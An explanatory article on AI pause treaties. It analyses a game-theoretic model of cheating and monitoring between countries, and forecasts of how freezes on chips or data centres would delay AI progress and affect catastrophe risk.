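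Inspectors with 12 months to look need a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Achieving that rate lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is better than racing. After two years, inspectors have less than half as long to look and need more than twice the detection rate. That lowers each country's payoff by 1.80, leaving 0.70, so both would rather race.

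Neither country would spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from cooperating. That amount can fund enough monitoring only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, and the catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. The table shows how this date changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
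| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and learns nothing from it | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. The same proportional cut in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country loses more by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. The model's range ends at 31.8 months, beyond which the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

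Deterrence in this sense is weak, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

The dates are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and his paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked the output. When he replaces the game's mild catastrophe risks with those of his main scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. The threat to restart, which is meant to deter the follower, is then not credible, and an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a lower set of risks, it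 works only until month 0.1.

The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the simulation, even a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while the follower cheated would be first to surpass human scientists. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack. The catch-up time shrinks whenever more compute speeds up the follower's own research, whether or not a temporary lead is valuable.

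### Domestic rules that can raise global risk

*Agreements Have a Clock* also tests rules that slow only the leader. When both countries race at full speed, the simulated chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. Two of the AI Futures Project's ideas, a monthly risk ceiling and a ban on using the newest models for research, reduce the risk posed by the leader's own programme from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. But if the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises to 97 per cent under the ceiling and 87 per cent under the ban.

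Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, which leaves two highly dangerous programmes instead of one. A rule that applies throughout development does better. If the leader can use only 5 per cent of its compute for capability research and must use 25 per cent for safety, the global risk falls to 41 per cent.

This result depends on an assumption about how the danger ends. Gan's main simulation stops when the first country reaches the top of the index, which in effect assumes that the winner can make the loser's AI harmless. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches the top, the risk is 99 per cent under racing, 99 per cent under the ceiling and 97 per cent under the ban on new models. The two rules then barely reduce the risk, but they no longer increase it. A joint pause of two years leaves a risk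 of 7 per cent in the main simulation and 79 per cent in the alternative.

### What a freeze on chips would change

During a pause that both countries respect, the follower's own research is the only part of its equation that changes, because it speeds up as compute grows. If compute stopped growing, that part would stay constant too, and the catch-up time would no longer depend on when the follower cheated.

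Gan doesn't model this case in the main text of his paper. His closest test halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens the catch-up time at the start from 12 to 13.3 months. The first four rows below are therefore inferences from his equation, with slower compute growth and his other figures unchanged.

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Months to catch up from the start | After one year | After two years |
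|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 10% | 14.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| 30% | 14.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| 130%, like the world's Nvidia stock | 13.0 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| 300%, as in Gan's model | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |

If compute does not grow, the follower always needs about 15 months to catch up, so the window does not shrink. Allowing slow growth keeps most of this benefit. At 30 per cent a year, the catch-up time would take almost ten years to fall to 6.89 months, the point at which cooperation fails in Gan's example. At 130 per cent, it would take nearly three years. A natural growth clause could therefore be compatible with a long pause if it set a low rate. The clause in the 2025 draft treaty does not set one.

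A freeze also has to come early. If compute grew at Gan's rate for one year and then stopped, the catch-up time would stay at about 10.4 months. After two years of growth, it would stay at about 6.6 months, below the level that cooperation requires. Exempting chips on order from the freeze would also shorten the catch-up time.

These figures assume that a follower that hides a training programme would still obey the limit on chips. They also assume that nobody finds better algorithms during the pause, though better algorithms would shorten the catch-up time without new hardware. But Gan also assumes that the secret programme can use all the compute the follower normally devotes to research. That would be hard if inspectors had a good register of chips, and a follower with only a few hidden chips would need longer to catch up.

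### Freezing chips while research continues

A data centre moratorium like the Sanders bill would do the opposite of the pause in Gan's model, limiting new computing capacity while companies kept training. One estimate of such a moratorium's effect comes from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool that predicts, among other things, when developers will build an automated coder. AI Futures Project defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI.

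With Kokotajlo's estimates as inputs, the model predicted an automated coder in 2030. Stopping all growth in the compute used for training and experiments at the start of 2027 moved the prediction to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 moved it only to March 2031, about a year later than without a freeze.

The reasoning behind the long delay goes roughly as follows:

- Researchers need compute for experiments, and growth in experimental compute supplies about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort.
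- Without that growth, progress in algorithms gradually slows towards 30 per cent of its former rate, averaging about half over twelve years.
- Training compute has also stopped growing. If it had been supplying about half of all progress, the total falls to around a quarter.

Timing matters so much because the freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep all the ones they have, so research at first continues almost as fast as before. If the automated coder is only a year away, most of the work is done before the shortage of chips has much effect.

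These numbers deserve limited weight because they come from an informal online comment by someone who works on the model, and the model's published version did not include this scenario. The starting forecast is also out of date, since Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. A freeze at the start of 2027 would then come only 18 months before the milestone. This timing is closer to the 2029 case than to the original one, so a nine-year delay now looks too long.

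Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also find that slower compute growth would delay AI considerably. They study the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady exponential rates for years. They derive from these trends and a simple model of research that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

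The paper then applies OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the old trend, this would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time by seven years. If compute stopped growing altogether, the paper's formula implies that progress would eventually stop, though it would fade gradually because the formula describes steady growth.

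Whitfill and colleagues checked this theory against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, larger training runs gave longer time horizons at roughly the predicted rate, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider this modest check decisive. They also assume that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, which rules out AI systems speeding up research on a fixed number of chips. Many supporters of a pause fear that AI systems will do this, and if they are right, a freeze on chips would delay progress by less than either estimate suggests.

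Companies would also adapt. According to *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, they would spend their money on better research with existing chips, or on power supplies for when construction resumes. A company with power supplies ready could install chips quickly once a temporary freeze ended, so some of the lost growth would return.

### Reasons to let chips accumulate

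In May 2026, a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If a freeze on chips stopped capacity from growing, prices would probably rise, and customers who couldn't pay would go without. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, argue that limiting computing "rations progress through politics". If a pause had already stopped training, the rationing would mainly affect the use of existing models, which there is less reason to restrict.

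More chips could also support safety work. AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs a lot of compute, for experiments or to monitor AI systems while they run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out how growth could free compute for this. Suppose a company normally uses half its compute to develop stronger models, and its compute quadruples in a year. If it waits a year before starting, it can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its compute. The remaining three eighths of the half it normally uses for development can go to safety.

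In Gan's scenario, a company spends that first year entirely on safety research, then puts all its spare compute into safety as it develops stronger models. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as he assumes in his main case. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

But in both papers, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute used for safety, regardless of the total. A company with frozen chips would therefore learn just as much in a year of pure safety research as one whose chips had quadrupled. Growth helps only afterwards, when the company has more compute to spare. If safety research needs large experiments, as the AI Futures Project suggests, the model understates the value of extra chips during the pause.

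#### When the pause ends

Gan also finds that a pause with growing compute can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. Part of the danger in his model comes from the time spent running powerful AI before developers have made it safe. A company that accumulates chips during the pause moves through the later stages faster, which shortens this dangerous period. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month development period lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that chance, because the company is already running dangerous models while it waits.

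AI Futures Project, by contrast, calls accumulated chips "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast burst of development if an international agreement broke down. To reduce that danger, it has proposed an arrangement for mutually assured destruction of compute.

The disagreement is largely about whether rapid development is dangerous in itself. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of an advance doubles its monthly danger but halves the time it takes, so the total danger stays the same. He acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if monthly danger rises faster than speed. It seems likely that it would, since developers would have less time to test one model before using it to build the next.

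#### Consent

A freeze on chips would also take away the chance the draft treaty gives China to catch up in hardware. This is a strong argument for letting compute grow if China would otherwise refuse to sign.

But the more China caught up in chips, the less time the United States would have to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader, and no help from the leader's discoveries, closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. No agreement would be possible at his baseline monitoring cost, though one could at least begin at half that cost.

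Inference-only chips, like those in the hardwired pause, could ease this conflict. Gan's equation includes only the compute available for research, so a country could add inference-only chips to serve customers without reaching the frozen frontier sooner. These chips could still contribute to training by generating the answers used in reinforcement learning. But anyone cheating would also need training-capable chips to update the model, and governments could keep the number of those chips fixed while the number of inference-only chips grew.
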